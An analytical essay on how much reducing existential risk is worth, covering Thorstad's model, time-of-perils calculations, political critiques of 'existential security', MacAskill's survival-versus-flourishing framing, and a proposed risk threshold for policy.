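Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which counts this century and everything that might follow. Multiplying the two gives fv, which doesn't depend on the current level of risk. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even removing all of it is worth just one century. A project that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

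More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's 20% risk by 10% is still worth only half a century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. In the original model, reducing the risk by 10% in this and every future century is worth five-ninths of a century. In all these versions, the same percentage reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, because a civilization that escapes one disaster will probably meet another soon.

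### If the danger is short

A short time of perils changes the result. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level s. A 10% cut in this century's risk (f = 0.1) is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term never exceeds fv. The second is the added chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With r at 20%, the values in centuries are:

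| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The running text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 for two centuries of peril and a later risk of 0.1%, but his own table and formula both give 16.)

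He compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of dying for one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time left.

The later safety also has to be unbroken. If the risk returned to 20% in one century out of every hundred, the 160 centuries in the table would fall to about eight.

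### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Thorstad finds the arguments for a short time of perils inconclusive. Yetter-Chappell (2025), in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, replies that they don't need to be conclusive, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the perils last two centuries and then the risk falls to 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by 10% would then be worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

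The fall in risk can also be gradual. A commenter on Yetter-Chappell's post objected that anyone who takes the time of perils seriously must believe in absurdly low risks in later centuries, but withdrew the objection after realizing that the risk only has to fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of the century. If it starts at 20% and falls this way, the risk in the hundredth century is still 0.2%, which hardly seems overconfident. Yet over a possible future of a billion years, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth over 10,000 centuries. This is a better reply to Thorstad than an appeal to sudden safety, but it requires the decline to continue almost indefinitely. If the risk stopped falling at 0.1% a century, the cut would be worth only about nine centuries.

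Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answers that his critics assign convenient probabilities without evidence. He argues that anyone can name a hypothesis with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10^−100. The version of the time of perils behind the highest estimates combines strong claims that risk is very high now, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He sees no obvious reason to give that combination a 1% chance.

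He also warns that each appeal to a small probability reduces the advantage that safety is supposed to have over other causes. His opponents make similar appeals about the size of future populations and about which moral theory is correct. If three such doubts each divide the value by a thousand, together they cancel a billionfold advantage.

In a comment under the post, Yetter-Chappell replied that he was explaining how expected value works, and that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils. He is right about the second point, since economists have at least proposed a mechanism by which risk could fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years would be overconfident. But Thorstad is right that the size of the probability matters. In the table's best case, a 10% chance of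 lasting safety makes the cut in risk worth about 16 centuries, while a 1 in 10,000 chance makes it worth just over a tenth of a century.

The case for some safety spending doesn't depend on this dispute. Thorstad allows that certain projects may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. Jones's estimates of justified spending on AI risk also support spending far more on security than governments do now, without making it the overriding goal.

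### Whose security?

Some critics object more to the word "security" than to the arithmetic. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, proposed "existential security" as a policy framework in 2020. He contrasted it with national security, which protects states, and human security, which protects individuals. He drew on securitization theory, which studies what happens when leaders present an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the public accepts the claim, it may also accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Sears wanted humanity's survival to be treated with that kind of urgency.

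Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, credit Sears with making explicit what others had assumed, but they think the framework is dangerous. One problem is who speaks for "humanity". Empires have committed violence in the name of humanity and civilization while treating some people as outside both. A single label also hides that some people create far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it.

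They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming like an army at the border, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat have an obvious target, but powers against everything that might make a future disaster possible could extend almost anywhere. Finally, security institutions developed around states and their enemies. Hobson and Corry fear that applying the same habits to the whole planet would produce a "global security elite" that serves the countries that are already dominant.

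*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, asks who gets to define existential catastrophe. If it means a loss of humanity's potential, somebody has to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's most influential approach relies on an unrepresentative moral outlook that prizes vast future populations and advanced technology. They want researchers to study extinction separately from questions about the ideal society, to bring in a wider range of people, and to give the public more say over policy.

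A defender of existential security can accept much of this and still make survival a priority. People don't need a theory of the ideal society to oppose an engineered plague, and poor countries would have the least protection against such a plague. Survival may also be an easier goal to agree on. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the EA Forum summary of the *Beyond Existential Risk* paper, thinks that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

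Concern for humanity's survival doesn't always lead to emergency rule. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria gave up some of their own research, and the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer through trade rules and subsidies. The political critique therefore applies much more strongly to secret monitoring and preventive policing than to clean indoor air. But when a remedy does require coercion, the question of who will control it remains, even if the motive is good.

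### Survival of what?

Even a safe future may fall far short of what people could achieve. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a nearly worthless future, from Flourishing, how good the future is if humanity survives. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the value of the future by multiplying the two.

Suppose a civilization has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would add as much as removing all risk of catastrophe. These numbers are close to MacAskill's views.

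MacAskill's low figure for flourishing depends on his belief that the best futures would be enormously better than a free, prosperous and peaceful world. If someone expected surviving futures to be 80% as good as the best, the problems of survival and flourishing would be the same size. MacAskill concedes that nobody yet knows how to improve the distant future reliably, so he concludes only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority.

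Minimizing existential risk can conflict with making the future as good as possible. Forethought imagines a world in which terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that danger, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse forever. Minimizing existential risk would mean choosing the government, even though a guaranteed 95% of the future's value is worth less in expectation than a 99% chance of all of it.

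The example depends on the danger lasting only a century. If the 1% risk returned every century, the world government would give the better expected result over any period of ten centuries or more. The example also depends on the harm being permanent. If people could dismantle the government once they had better defenses, they would lose much less than 5%.

One defense of putting existential risk first is that almost all futures are either excellent or nearly worthless, so little else could matter. Some people expect any decent civilization to discover what is good and pursue it. Forethought objects that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, and that different groups might divide the stars and use them in very different ways. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that most ways of locking in a bad choice would destroy over 90% of the future's value, and so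 would already count as existential catastrophes. This keeps existential risk first by broadening the definition of existential catastrophe, but the broader the definition, the more someone has to decide what a good future is, which Cremer and Kemp object to.

Liberty and experimentation matter because nobody knows in advance which future is best. A government that bans unfamiliar ways of living for the sake of safety loses evidence about how people might live better.

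### An aim, a threshold or one value among several

An authority that put existential security above every other goal would always have a reason to demand further sacrifices, because the possibility of catastrophe, unlike a war, never ends. In Thorstad's simple model, permanently halving the risk in every century is worth v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. That is the value of 100 centuries when the risk is 1%, and of 10,000 centuries when it is 0.01%, so each halving is worth more than the last. The authority would also have no obvious point to stop, because nobody can see a yearly risk fall from one in a million to one in two million.

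Treating security as one value among several avoids this, but makes security easy to neglect. Each small increase in risk may seem worth accepting for a new product or a military advantage, and many such increases could add up to a large danger.

A threshold seems better than either. While the risk is above an agreed level, reducing it would take priority over most other goals. Below that level, security would have no special priority. One candidate is 0.01% per century, which is close to the upper limit on natural extinction risk estimated from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. Humanity has always lived with a natural risk of roughly that size or less.

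No one can measure total existential risk that precisely, so governments would need limits for particular dangers. US nuclear regulators similarly aim for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. For engineered pandemics, a limit might specify the share of transmission in public buildings that clean air must prevent. The public should have a say in these limits, because experts can estimate a risk but have no special authority to decide how much of it others should accept.

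The means of reaching the threshold also need limits. A policy that destroys the ability to remove leaders or publish criticism should require much stronger justification than one that costs money, because a later generation can recover money more easily. Bostrom called his principle of maximizing the chance of avoiding catastrophe "a rule of thumb", which leaves room for such exceptions. MacAskill's goal, "viatopia", likewise combines very low existential risk with open options, a variety of moral views and careful collective decisions.

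The case for treating existential security as an emergency priority is strongest when the danger will be short. If lasting safety followed two centuries of peril, temporary sacrifices could secure a long future. But if the peril lasted fifty centuries, emergency powers kept in place throughout would be permanent for everyone living under them.
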